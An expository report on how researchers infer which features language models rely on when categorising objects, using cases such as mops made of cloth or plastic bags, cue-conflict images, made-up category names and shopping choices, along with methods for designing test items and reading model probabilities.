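# Inferring which concepts language models rely on from how they categorise things

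## What it means for a language model to rely on a concept

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions. Answering often involves sorting things into categories, such as deciding whether a symptom is an emergency, an email is spam or an object is a mop. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked what people rely on when they sort things, and usually treat this as a question about concepts. Researchers now ask the same question about language models. The answer is harder to guess for a model, because it can use a word fluently without relying on the properties that people rely on.

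In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave the two models short stories about household objects. In one story, Jane wants to wipe up a spill, so she attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. In another version, the bundle consists of plastic bags. After each story, they asked whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop. In a sample prompt from the paper, GPT-3 answered yes for the cloth and no for the bags.

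The model may have responded to the objects' material, their ability to soak up water, or the words used to describe them, since all three differ. Shape alone cannot explain the different answers, because both objects are a floppy bundle on a long stick, and neither can Jane's purpose, which was the same both times. Material and absorbency are separate properties, even though they vary together here. "Cloth" presumably appears near "mop" in ordinary writing more often than "plastic bags" does, so a network could produce both answers from word patterns, without using absorbency.

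A *category* is a group of things that share a name, such as mops, and a *category judgement* is an answer that places an item in a category or excludes it. A *feature* is a property of the item, such as its shape, material or purpose. Researchers who study the internals of models also use "feature" to mean a measurable pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This report calls such a pattern an *internal feature*.

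"Concept" is harder to define. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a mental representation that refers to mops from the body of information that someone uses to decide what is a mop. The plastic bag case concerns that information. For a language model, a *concept* is whatever in the model governs how it applies a category word across items and tasks. A rule that governs one yes/no question but no longer applies when the question changes is not much of a concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts, and they add that it need not match any category for which people have a word. Whatever governs a model's use of "mop" may therefore not correspond neatly to shape, material or purpose.

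Experimenters can also ask in different ways. In a *forced choice*, the experimenter fixes the possible answers, such as yes or no, a rating from 1 to 7, or a list of options. In *free generation*, the model answers an open question in its own words, and in *free naming*, it supplies the category word itself. A model that answers yes to "Is this a mop?" might call the same object something else when asked to name it.

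### Why correct answers do not identify the feature

An ordinary mop has a long handle and an absorbent head, its maker intended it for cleaning floors, and descriptions of it often include words like "bucket" and "spill". A hammer has none of these features. A model could use any one of them, or several together, to categorise both objects correctly.

A rough count shows how many rules could produce the same answers. If the answer depends on four features, each present or absent (mop-like shape, absorbent material, floor-cleaning purpose and mop-like vocabulary in the description), there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A rule assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Most are implausible. If we exclude the rules on which adding a mop-like feature can turn a yes into a no, and the two that give every object the same answer, 166 remain. All 166 give yes for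 the ordinary mop, which has all four features, and no for the hammer, which has none. We therefore can't infer which of these rules a model uses from a perfect score on objects like these, however many the test contains.

The plastic bags are a better test because they separate the features. If only the material changes, a "no" reduces the 166 rules to 19, all of which require absorbent material. But if removing the word "cloth" also makes the description less mop-like, 83 rules remain, including one that depends only on vocabulary. These numbers are only illustrative, since real features come in degrees and real models do not answer with perfect consistency, but they give a fair idea of how many fewer rules a careless test item eliminates.

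Linguists met this problem before researchers tested how language models categorise objects. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the standard example, which concerns verbs that must agree with their subjects. After "the keys", a model that tracks the subject and a model that copies the number of the nearest noun both continue with "are". After "the keys to the cabinet", the first model still continues with "are", but the second continues with "is". Millière and Buckner conclude that good performance is only defeasible evidence of the underlying ability, since a model can give correct answers without it. Failure is just as ambiguous, because something unrelated to the ability may have caused it.

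*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) bears on how seriously to take the explanation from word patterns. It tested twelve open models, from 14 million to 32 billion parameters, on 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as "airplanes" and "fast". It measured how probable each model made the word "fast" after phrases like "red airplanes are" and "airplanes with broken engines are". The probability should be lower for the airplanes with broken engines. At every size, models got this comparison right only about half the time (45% to 58%), which is what guessing would give.

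Mun and colleagues then checked whether, across all their comparisons, models did better on pairs whose words often occur together in the training text. The correlation never rose above 0.14 and was statistically significant for only one of the twelve models, so frequent co-occurrence does not give a model flexible knowledge of a category. This doesn't show that models ignore co-occurrence, though. A model that associates "airplanes" with "fast" regardless of the engine looks very much like one that relies on word associations. All twelve models were base models, which had not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

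### Accounts of concepts and what they predict

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of how people categorise. They did not design these accounts for language models, but we can test each account's predictions against a model's answers without settling whether the model has a mind.

The oldest account treats a concept as a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the stock example of a bachelor, defined as an unmarried man. If "absorbs water" is part of the definition of a mop, the plastic bags do not count as a mop, whatever other mop-like features they have. Definitions do not explain why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify apples more quickly.

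Prototype theory, which began with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, was built around that finding. In this theory, an item belongs to a category if it has enough of the properties that members typically have. The bags lose one property and keep several, so the theory predicts a lower rating, but not necessarily a "no". Exemplar theory replaces the list of properties with a few remembered instances, such as one metal spoon and one wooden one. The judgement then depends on which mops the judge has come across, and remembering a single odd mop can lead the judge to accept an object that is far from the average.

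Both accounts struggle with cases where people look past resemblance. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Causal theories (which philosophers call the "theory theory") explain this by saying that people rely on beliefs about what makes a thing the way it is. For artefacts, Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman (2004) proposed in *Assessing the Causal Structure of Function* that an object's physical structure and the user's action are the immediate causes of its perceived function, while its design history and the user's goal are more distant causes. The mop stories come from their work. On a causal account, the bags fail because they will not soak up the water, so bags made of an absorbent plastic should pass and waterproofed cloth should fail. A rule that the material must be cloth predicts the reverse.

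According to conceptual atomism, concepts such as BIRD have no internal structure and refer to things through their relation to the world. It is a theory of what concepts refer to, and it makes no particular prediction about the bags.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now largely accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and causal knowledge, and draw on different ones on different occasions, even for the same subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that prototypes work best for quick, unreflective judgements. If something similar holds for language models, a model may rely on one feature when answering a bare yes/no question and another when the question invites explanation.

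### From a prompt to an answer

A model does not read words directly. Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "it" can come to reflect what "it" refers to, and a further step transforms the result. After the last layer the model computes a score z, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

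p(token) = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user can often choose. If "yes" has a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1 (invented numbers), and we ignore every other token, the probability of "yes" is 88% at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. Raising the temperature leaves the scores unchanged but makes the less likely answer more probable. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a study of word associations, found that higher temperatures made models' responses more varied, as the formula implies, but that the effect on how typical the responses were of human ones was harder to predict.

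A single "yes" is weak evidence about a category judgement. An experimenter can instead read the probability of "yes" directly, or ask many times and count the answers. Musker and Pavlick read the probabilities from GPT-3, but OpenAI did not reveal them for GPT-4, so they asked GPT-4 each question ten times. When they tried both methods on GPT-3, the results correlated at 0.96. Ten answers still give only a coarse estimate. If the true probability is 73%, the observed share will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of "yes" also depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

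### Varying with a feature, encoding it and using it

The claim that a language model relies on an object's material when it applies the word "mop" can mean three things: the model's answers vary with the material, the material can be read from the model's activations, or the model uses that information to reach its answer. Prompts and answers are enough to test the first, but testing the other two requires examining the model's internals.

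A *hidden state* is the vector of activations that a model computes for a token at a given layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as cloth or plastic, from hidden states. A *direction* is a line through the space of hidden states, and how far a state lies along it may indicate how strongly some property is present. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few patterns, or latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each latent stands for one recognisable thing. In an *intervention*, researchers alter the hidden state while the model runs, for example by removing a direction, and see whether the answer changes.

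A model's answers about what counts as a mop can vary with the material even if the model doesn't use material itself, because it may be responding to absorbency or to the word "cloth". Material can also be readable from the model's hidden states without affecting its answers. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), training instils only those distinctions that help to predict text. The difference between cloth and plastic helps to predict a lot of text that has nothing to do with mops, so finding it in the hidden states is little evidence that the model relies on it when applying the word "mop". *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that hidden states hold plenty of information that never shows up in the output. A probe trained to read material from the hidden states can even succeed by memorising which words appeared. *Geometrically Disentangling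 Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this by giving the probe a control task in which each word has a random label.

Millière and Buckner call these the information condition and the use condition, and they require both before saying that a model represents something. In their example, which is again grammatical number, a probe may recover from the hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural. If erasing that information, and nothing else, makes the model choose the wrong verb form, the model was using it.

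Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from its hidden states. Their probe read truth from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the latents that the probe weighted most, some of which also ranked high for their influence on the model's answer. Removing the latents that ranked high on both measures flipped about 10% of the answers on average over five runs, and up to 27% with a larger set. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe still had some effect, flipping about 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random latents.

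## Designing test items that separate the candidate features

The plastic bags differ from the thick cloth in several ways at once, so a "no" for the bags doesn't show which feature the model relied on. Better items can show this, and the procedure for designing them is much the same for any category.

Designing test items starts with listing every feature that could plausibly produce the answers, including superficial ones. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested whether GPT-3 sorted reviews by sentiment or by features such as length, capital letters, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food". Two descriptions of the same object, such as a mop, can easily differ in one of these superficial features without the experimenter noticing.

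The experimenter then writes items in which the features no longer go together. The table below lists five bundles that Jane might attach to her stick. Each of the three right-hand columns also shows how a model would answer "Is this a mop?" if it relied on that feature alone.

| Bundle on the stick | Consists of cloth | Soaks up water | Description contains "cloth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| thick cloth | yes | yes | yes |
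| waxed cloth | yes | no | yes |
| cotton towels | yes | yes | no |
| blotting paper | no | yes | no |
| plastic bags | no | no | no |

No two columns are the same, so the five answers can distinguish the three explanations. A "yes" to the waxed cloth would count against absorbency, and a "no" to the towels would count against both absorbency and material. Blotting paper is a better choice than sponges for the fourth row because "sponge" presumably appears near "mop" in a lot of writing, and a "yes" to sponges could come from that association. Writing these predictions down before running the model helps avoid choosing an explanation to fit the results, since almost any set of answers fits some mixture of features.

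The two versions of a story should differ only in the feature being tested. If one version reads "a bundle of thick cloth", the other should read "a bundle of waxed cloth", and not "some cloth that Jane had treated with wax so that water ran off it", which is longer and draws attention to the water. Control items help to interpret the other results. An ordinary mop and a hammer show whether the model is answering the question at all. A reworded story with no feature changed shows how much the answers vary with wording alone, and a story that leaves a feature unmentioned shows which answer the model favours without that information.

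### A worked example

Suppose a model answers "Is this a mop?" many times for each of four versions of the story, with these rates of "yes" (the numbers are invented):

| | Made for mopping | Not made for mopping |
|---|---|---|
| Intact structure | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Altered structure | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The effect of structure is the average of the upper row minus the average of the lower row:

(0.95 + 0.85)/2 − (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

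The same calculation on the columns gives the effect of the object's history:

(0.95 + 0.30)/2 − (0.85 + 0.10)/2 = 0.625 − 0.475 = 0.15

The answers vary with both features, but far more with structure. An experimenter who tested only the first and last cells would see the rate fall from 0.95 to 0.10 and could not tell how much of that 0.85 fall came from each feature. If the rates in the other two cells were swapped, the effect of history would be 0.70 and the effect of structure 0.15, yet this experimenter would see the same numbers.

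Psychologists call a design that includes every combination *factorial*. It can also show whether one feature matters more when another is missing. Here the right history adds 0.10 to the rate for intact objects and 0.20 for altered ones, but most of this apparent interaction arises because the rate for intact objects is already close to 1 and has little room to rise. A fairer comparison uses the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, and ignoring all other tokens, the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". The right history raises that difference by similar amounts, 1.21 for intact objects and 1.35 for altered ones.

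Factorial designs grow quickly. Four features with two values each need 16 versions of every story, while a *one-at-a-time* design needs only five, a baseline and one version for each altered feature. In the example, the smaller design would put the effect of structure at 0.65 and that of history at 0.10, which ranks them correctly. But it would test history only on intact objects, where responses are already near the ceiling and an effect of history has the least room to appear. It also could not measure how the features combine.

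### Mops, pencils and whistles

Musker and Pavlick took their one-at-a-time design from the experiment in which Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman tested their causal theory on people. The theory's most distinctive prediction is *screening off*. If an object's design history matters mainly because it shaped the object, then history should make little further difference once a story describes the structure in full. Likewise, the user's goal should make little further difference once the story describes what the user did. Altering the structure should therefore lower the ratings more than altering the history, and altering the action should lower them more than altering the goal, though every alteration should lower them at least a little.

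The three objects were a mop, a lightly burned stick that serves as a pencil, and a sea shell with a broken tip that serves as a whistle. In the mop story with an altered history, the cloth and stick become attached by accident while Jane clears the attic. In the version with an altered structure, the mop has plastic bags instead of cloth. When the goal is altered, John picks the object up absent-mindedly while looking for something to eat. When the action is altered, he presses the bare end of the stick against the spill. For each story, Musker and Pavlick asked whether John was likely to have wiped up the spill, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop.

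They call the last of these the naming question, although it is a forced choice in which the experimenter supplies the name and the model only accepts, rejects or rates it.

The table gives the rank correlation between each model's answers and people's ratings in the original experiment. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model put the conditions in the same order as people did.

| | Yes/no answers | Ratings from 1 to 7 |
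|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The 0.81 overstates how closely GPT-3 matched people. The theory makes six comparisons between a close cause and a distant one (structure against history and action against goal, for each of the three questions), and GPT-3's yes/no answers agreed with four of them, when coin tosses would agree with three on average. GPT-3 also answered the three questions in nearly the same way, with correlations of at least 0.93 between them. People and GPT-4 distinguished between being a mop and having worked as one on this occasion. People's answers about the spill and about function correlated at 0.99, but their answers about the name correlated with these at only 0.64 and 0.60. The corresponding correlations for GPT-4 were 0.95, 0.58 and 0.54.

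On the naming question, structure had the largest effect for people and GPT-4, which makes sense because holding a mop upside down doesn't turn it into something else. For GPT-3, the action had the largest effect.

In a second experiment with a small factorial design, Musker and Pavlick altered the history, the goal or both, and left structure and action unchanged. They asked GPT-4 for ratings, and only on the questions about outcome and function. Each alteration lowered the ratings, and the two together lowered them further, as in people. GPT-4's yes/no answers in the main experiment had shown no such effect of history or goal, so a yes/no format can hide a small effect.

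The stories fall short of the procedure above. The opening of the pencil story is 75 words long when Jane makes the object on purpose and 42 when it drops out of the fireplace ash. In the mop story with the accidental history, John still sees "the object that Jane had made". Musker and Pavlick point out that the whistle story with the altered action is also flawed. John whispers his dog's name into the shell, which is supposed to fail but may well bring the dog, and GPT-3 answered as if it would. Its answer changed when they replaced the name with a random word.

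One flaw in the test items biases them against the main result. The mop story mentions the water spill five times in the unaltered version and in the versions with altered structure and altered action, but only three times in the versions with altered history and altered goal. A model that relied on floor-cleaning vocabulary would have marked those last two down most, but GPT-4 did the opposite.

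The order of presentation is harder to dismiss. Both models saw the unaltered story first and then the altered ones, with their own earlier answers still in the prompt. This copies what the human participants experienced, but it also lets a model compare the stories and notice what has changed. Musker and Pavlick tried five other set-ups on GPT-3, but not on GPT-4. Most of these showed the model one story at a time, and the correlation with people dropped to between 0.28 and 0.50. Their results are good evidence that GPT-4, in 2023 and in this set-up, based an object's name more on its structure than on its history or use.

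In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) varied one feature at a time, using pictures and newer models. They showed five vision-language models (which take images as well as text) a picture of an object with a made-up name, then an altered picture, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether both could have the name. They used 11 kinds of alteration, each in up to 20 steps, and collected 2,400 ratings from 30 people for comparison. Adding or removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, for both models and people, while changing the background or colour mostly made little difference.

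The models were much more lenient, however. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings stayed between 4 and 6. One reason may be a tendency to agree regardless of what is shown. In a control experiment, Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of unrelated objects, and it gave a 6, meaning "agree", in 30% of cases. High ratings from a model with this tendency are weak evidence that its categories are broad. Differences in its ratings between alterations are more trustworthy, because the tendency raises the ratings for all alterations.

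Even those differences depend on how strong each alteration is. Ten steps of removing parts may be a bigger change than ten steps of tinting the picture, and the two have no common unit of comparison. The mop stories have the same problem, since a milder change in structure might have mattered less than the accident in the attic.

### Setting two features against each other

A more direct way to compare two features is a *cue conflict*, an item in which they point to different categories. The best-known example is an experiment on image classifiers by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in 2019. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If the classifier gives the category of the shape n_s times and that of the texture n_t times, then

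shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

In an invented example, a classifier shown 100 images names the shape 30 times, the texture 50 times and something else 20 times. Its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%, because the measure excludes the 20 other answers. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image classifier, relied mostly on texture, whereas people relied on shape.

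Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, showed that networks' apparent preference for texture came partly from the test images, in which style transfer had spread the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat. They gradually whitened the background and measured whether a network's internal representation of an image was closer to that of another image with the same shape or one with the same texture. For a standard convolutional network, the share of shape decisions rose from 2% to slightly over half. Several other networks reached 70% to 80%.

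Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the two cues in these images were never properly separate. Style transfer defines texture by statistics of a network's internal features, not by what people would recognise as texture, and it also transfers some of the shape. They found that how well networks recognised a category from the texture cue was correlated with how well they recognised it from silhouettes or outlines, which would not be expected if the texture cue carried no shape information. Written descriptions can also mix features, as "floor cloth" does by indicating both a material and a purpose.

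One of the cues was also often hard to see. When people had to identify the texture in the stylised images, their agreement was only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a network ignores a texture that people struggle to recognise, that doesn't show that it prefers shape.

The formula doesn't measure how often a model recognises either feature. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. The shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. For the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, average accuracy on the original images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when any of the networks' categories could count as the answer, and 20% and 30% when only the benchmark's own categories could. Applying the formula to these averages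 gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

To fix this, they use cleaner images and report a separate score for each cue. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct category in the model's full ranking, so second place scores 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. On the new images, human agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. A standard network whose texture preference was 0.77 on the old images scored 0.49 on the new ones, which is effectively no preference. However, scores for how well a model recognises each cue alone do not directly show which cue it follows when both are present and equally clear.

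Cue conflict remains useful if the experimenter balances the items. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, did this for seven conflicts, including left against right, foreground against background, and an object against a word printed over it. They used every ordered pair of 16 categories, so each category appeared equally often in each role. With seven images per pair, a conflict between two cues has 7 × 16 × 15 = 1,680 images. Without this balance, a model biased towards answering "dog" would seem to rely on whichever cue showed dogs more often.

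They also measured how close each decision was. Their measure of evenness equals 1 − 2|q − 0.5|, where q is one cue's share of the total probability the model gives to the two cues. If one model gives the object 60% on every image and another gives it 99%, both choose the object every time and get a bias of 100%, but the first has an evenness of 0.80 and the second 0.02.

The models in this study date from 2025 and 2026, and their preferences varied widely. People chose the object over the printed word 67.5% of the time. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5% depending on the model's size. A preference found in one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even if the two are closely related. Instructions could also override some of these preferences. In the four models for which Gavrikov and colleagues give full figures, an instruction aimed at the printed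 word raised the share of word answers to over 98%, including in two models that chose the word about 10% of the time or less without it.

### Examples that leave the rule open

A model may know from its training text what things in familiar categories are called, in which case its answers reflect both that knowledge and how it generalises. Experimenters can avoid this by teaching the model a new category in the prompt, with examples that fit two rules equally well.

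Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 sixteen reviews labelled 1 or 0. In one set, every review labelled 1 was positive and about a film, and every review labelled 0 was negative and about a restaurant, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on reviews where the two rules disagree, such as positive reviews of restaurants, and measured the share of its answers that matched each rule. Each answer matches exactly one rule, so the two shares add up to 1, and 0.5 means no preference. GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to length, punctuation and most other alternatives. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while a version trained further to follow instructions used meaning.

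More examples show which rule is right only if some of them separate the features. A hundred positive film reviews and a hundred negative restaurant reviews would not show whether the rule depends on sentiment or topic, because the two vary together. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) makes this point about its own test, in which up to twenty examples gradually single out the intended feature because the features vary independently.

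Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, applied the method to colour and shape. They photographed simple coloured solids and presented them to versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o as either images or descriptions. In one task, the model is told that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", then names a yellow cube. It answers "dax" if it goes by shape and "fep" if it goes by colour. In another, the model sees three objects of the same shape and colour with one made-up name, and decides whether the name extends to an object that shares only the shape or only the colour. In a third task, which uses no names, the model picks the odd one out from a set where one object differs in colour and another in shape. The score is the share of choices by shape minus the share by colour.

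All three models leaned towards shape overall, and in the two naming tasks they did so more strongly when they saw images than when they read descriptions. With descriptions, the models also favoured whichever feature came first, so "an object that has shape cube and color red" produced more choices by shape than the same phrase with the colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat early mention as a sign of relevance, as a human reader might. Describing a mop's structure before its purpose in every item would therefore bias the results towards structure. Reversing the order in half of the items would balance this effect.

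In the odd-one-out task with four to six objects, Gemini 1.5 showed the usual pattern, a stronger preference for shape with images than with text. With three objects, its preference for shape was stronger in both formats, but text now produced the stronger preference. Allen and colleagues found no explanation. A set of three, such as a green cube, a yellow cube and a green cylinder, contains no two objects that match in both colour and shape, whereas the larger sets always contain at least two and so establish what is normal. This may or may not be why the results changed. An experiment with only one set size would have found a difference between images and text, but not that it depends on the number of objects.

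More examples also give stronger evidence for a narrow concept over a broader one when both fit. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers and judges which others belong to the same hidden concept. A standard model of the game assumes that the examples are a random sample from the concept, so each has a probability of one divided by the number of members in the concept. For the examples 2 and 8, "powers of two from 2 to 64" has six members and "even numbers up to 100" has fifty, so the narrower concept makes the examples (50/6)² ≈ 69 times as probable. By the same logic, three green cubes called "dax" are some evidence that only green cubes are daxes. When Allen and colleagues varied the order of the features in the task with a single name, Claude and GPT-4o never extended the name at all. The models may have had no preference between shape and colour, or they may have sensibly inferred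 a narrow category.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples from this game. After a single number, people accepted both its neighbours and numbers that fit the same rule, such as being a multiple of five, while o1-mini accepted little beyond the number itself. Given several examples, o1-mini followed mathematical rules and was less likely than people to accept numbers simply because they were close. The measured difference was small, however. When Bazigaran and Sohn fitted the standard model to the answers, the weight on rules as opposed to closeness was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, and the fit to o1-mini was considerably worse.

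### Inferring the category from a later choice

All these methods use a category word, or at least ask which things belong together. It is also possible to leave the category unmentioned and infer it from what the model does next. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, took this approach with shopping. According to the economic theory they tested, people first classify a purchase as *hedonic*, a treat, or *functional*, a practical need, and the classification then changes how much weight they give to quality and to price. A buyer chooses the more expensive of two products if

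(weight on quality) × (gap in quality) > (weight on price) × (gap in price)

The theory therefore predicts that buyers will choose the premium product more often when the context suggests a treat, and that they will do so because they have become more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price.

The study follows most of the procedure at the start of this section. Its 100 products, from chefs' knives to fishing reels, have descriptions that match in length and omit brand names. Each pair of options appears in both orders, and a neutral version of each question gives no hint of the kind of purchase. To test the second prediction, Sun and colleagues varied the price while holding the description constant, then varied the description while holding the price constant.

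All twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the premium product more often after a hedonic cue than after a functional one, on average more than twice as often. On neutral questions, which had no cue, the rate of premium choices was much closer to the hedonic rate than to the functional rate. Most of the difference therefore came from functional cues making models choose the premium product less often than usual, which a comparison of the two kinds of cue alone would not have shown.

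The second prediction did badly. The models made the choices the theory predicted, but mostly not for the reasons it gives. Sensitivity could be measured in ten of the models, which with five types of cue gives fifty combinations. Both sensitivities moved as predicted in only 26% of these, compared with the 25% expected if each had moved up or down independently at random.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models do something like classifying the purchase. They placed eight other shopping requests before a neutral question, without showing what anyone had bought. Making all eight requests hedonic instead of functional raised the rate of premium choices from 49% to 74%. Cues also had the most effect on products that are neither clearly treats nor clearly necessities, and on choices where the model was undecided without a cue. Sun and colleagues measured that last effect in the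 models' scores, not in rates of choice, so it can't be explained by a ceiling like the one in the worked example.

Sun and colleagues state that the cues never mention price or quality, but some of their printed examples do. One functional cue for the knife refers to a replacement "without overpaying", another describes a page sorted by price, and the matching hedonic cue mentions notes on quality. A model could respond to these words directly, without classifying anything. That can't fully explain the results, because the pair of cues with the largest effect contrasts a small reward after a demanding project with an ordinary purchase, and mentions neither price nor quality.

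A more serious rival explanation is that the models inferred something about the shopper rather than the purchase. Someone who has just made eight indulgent requests probably likes nice things, so a helpful assistant would recommend the better knife. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility, but their items cannot exclude it. A further set of items could test it by attributing the eight earlier requests to eight other customers. If the premium choices still rose, a guess about this customer's tastes would be a much less likely explanation.

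## Asking forced-choice questions and recovering features from the answers

Once the test items separate the features, the experimenter has to decide how to ask about the items. The table shows four forced choices about Jane's bundle of plastic bags on a stick.

| Question | What the answer measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a mop? | whether the object is close enough to deserve the name | how close it is, and any general tendency to say yes |
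| How well does "mop" fit, from 1 to 7? | the degree of fit | whether the model would use the name at all |
| Is this a mop, a broom or a duster? | which name fits best | whether any of the names fits well |
| Which is the odd one out: this, a broom or a sponge? | which two of the three are most alike | how alike they are, and what the model would call them |

Answers in two formats can therefore seem to conflict when they don't. A model may pick "mop" from the list because "broom" and "duster" fit even worse, and still answer no to "Is this a mop?" Ratings can reveal small effects that yes/no answers miss, as they did for GPT-4 in Musker and Pavlick's study. But two models may use the same scale differently, so a rating of 5 may not indicate the same judgment from both.

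The odd-one-out question, or *triplet* task, contains no category word, and the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, give the example of a tomato. Someone who sees a tomato, milk and a table will probably pair the tomato with the milk, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine instead. Next to a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick, since both are red, or with the rock, since people can throw both. Asking about an object in many such contexts brings out many of its features without the experimenter having to name them.

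*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) compares triplets with two older methods. People who list an object's features may leave out an obvious one, such as "is an animal", and mention an obscure one, such as "is found in Florida". People who rate objects on a preset list of features can reveal only the features that the researchers thought of. Triplets avoid both problems, but they measure similarity, and the features that make a model group a mop with a sponge may not be the ones that govern its use of the word "mop".

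Triplet tasks also take a lot of questions. A set of 1,854 objects contains about 1.7 million pairs but 1.06 billion triplets. For smaller or simpler sets, similarity ratings of pairs can be enough. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) collected such ratings from GPT models and recovered the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, which psychologists had already found in human judgements.

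### Reading probabilities or counting answers

If a model answers with a single word at a temperature of 1, the probability it assigns to "yes" equals the share of "yes" answers it would give over an unlimited number of runs. But chat models often begin with other words, such as "Based on the description". Sun and Zhang (2025) developed a method for handling such answers in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*. They had GPT-4o choose between two brands of nappies, or neither, at 16 prices, with 1,000 runs at each price. The token that settled the choice came sixth on average, but its position varied a lot between runs.

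Their solution is to read the probabilities at that deciding token, wherever it falls, and rescale them so that the options add up to 1:

share(option) = p(option) / (sum of p over all options)

This is the probability that the run will end in that choice, given the words the model has already written. Its average over many runs therefore equals the long-run share of sampled answers that make that choice, provided the temperature is 1 and the software samples from the whole vocabulary.

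Averaging the model's probabilities gives a precise estimate in far fewer runs than counting its answers. Suppose the probability of "mop" rises from 0.01 to 0.49 when the plastic bags become cloth. The most likely answer is "no" both times, so a single answer to each version will probably show no difference, while the probabilities show a large one. In the nappy experiment, the variance from run to run was 0.0046 for the probabilities and 0.1109 for the choices, so counting would need about 24 times as many runs to estimate the share equally precisely. When estimating the model's sensitivity to price, using probabilities reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 20 with GPT-4o and 6 with the newer GPT-5.2.

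This advantage disappears if the text before the deciding token already determines the answer. A model that reasons for a paragraph and then writes "so the answer is" will give one option a probability close to 1. The uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model writes, and only repeated runs can measure that. Many current models reason before they answer, so counting answers over repeated runs is often unavoidable.

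The two methods can disagree badly when the experimenter reads the probabilities at the first token of the reply, as researchers used to do. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), this made sense for base models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested the practice on six chat models of the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. The option with the highest probability at the first token differed from the written answer in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and in as few as 13% for the largest.

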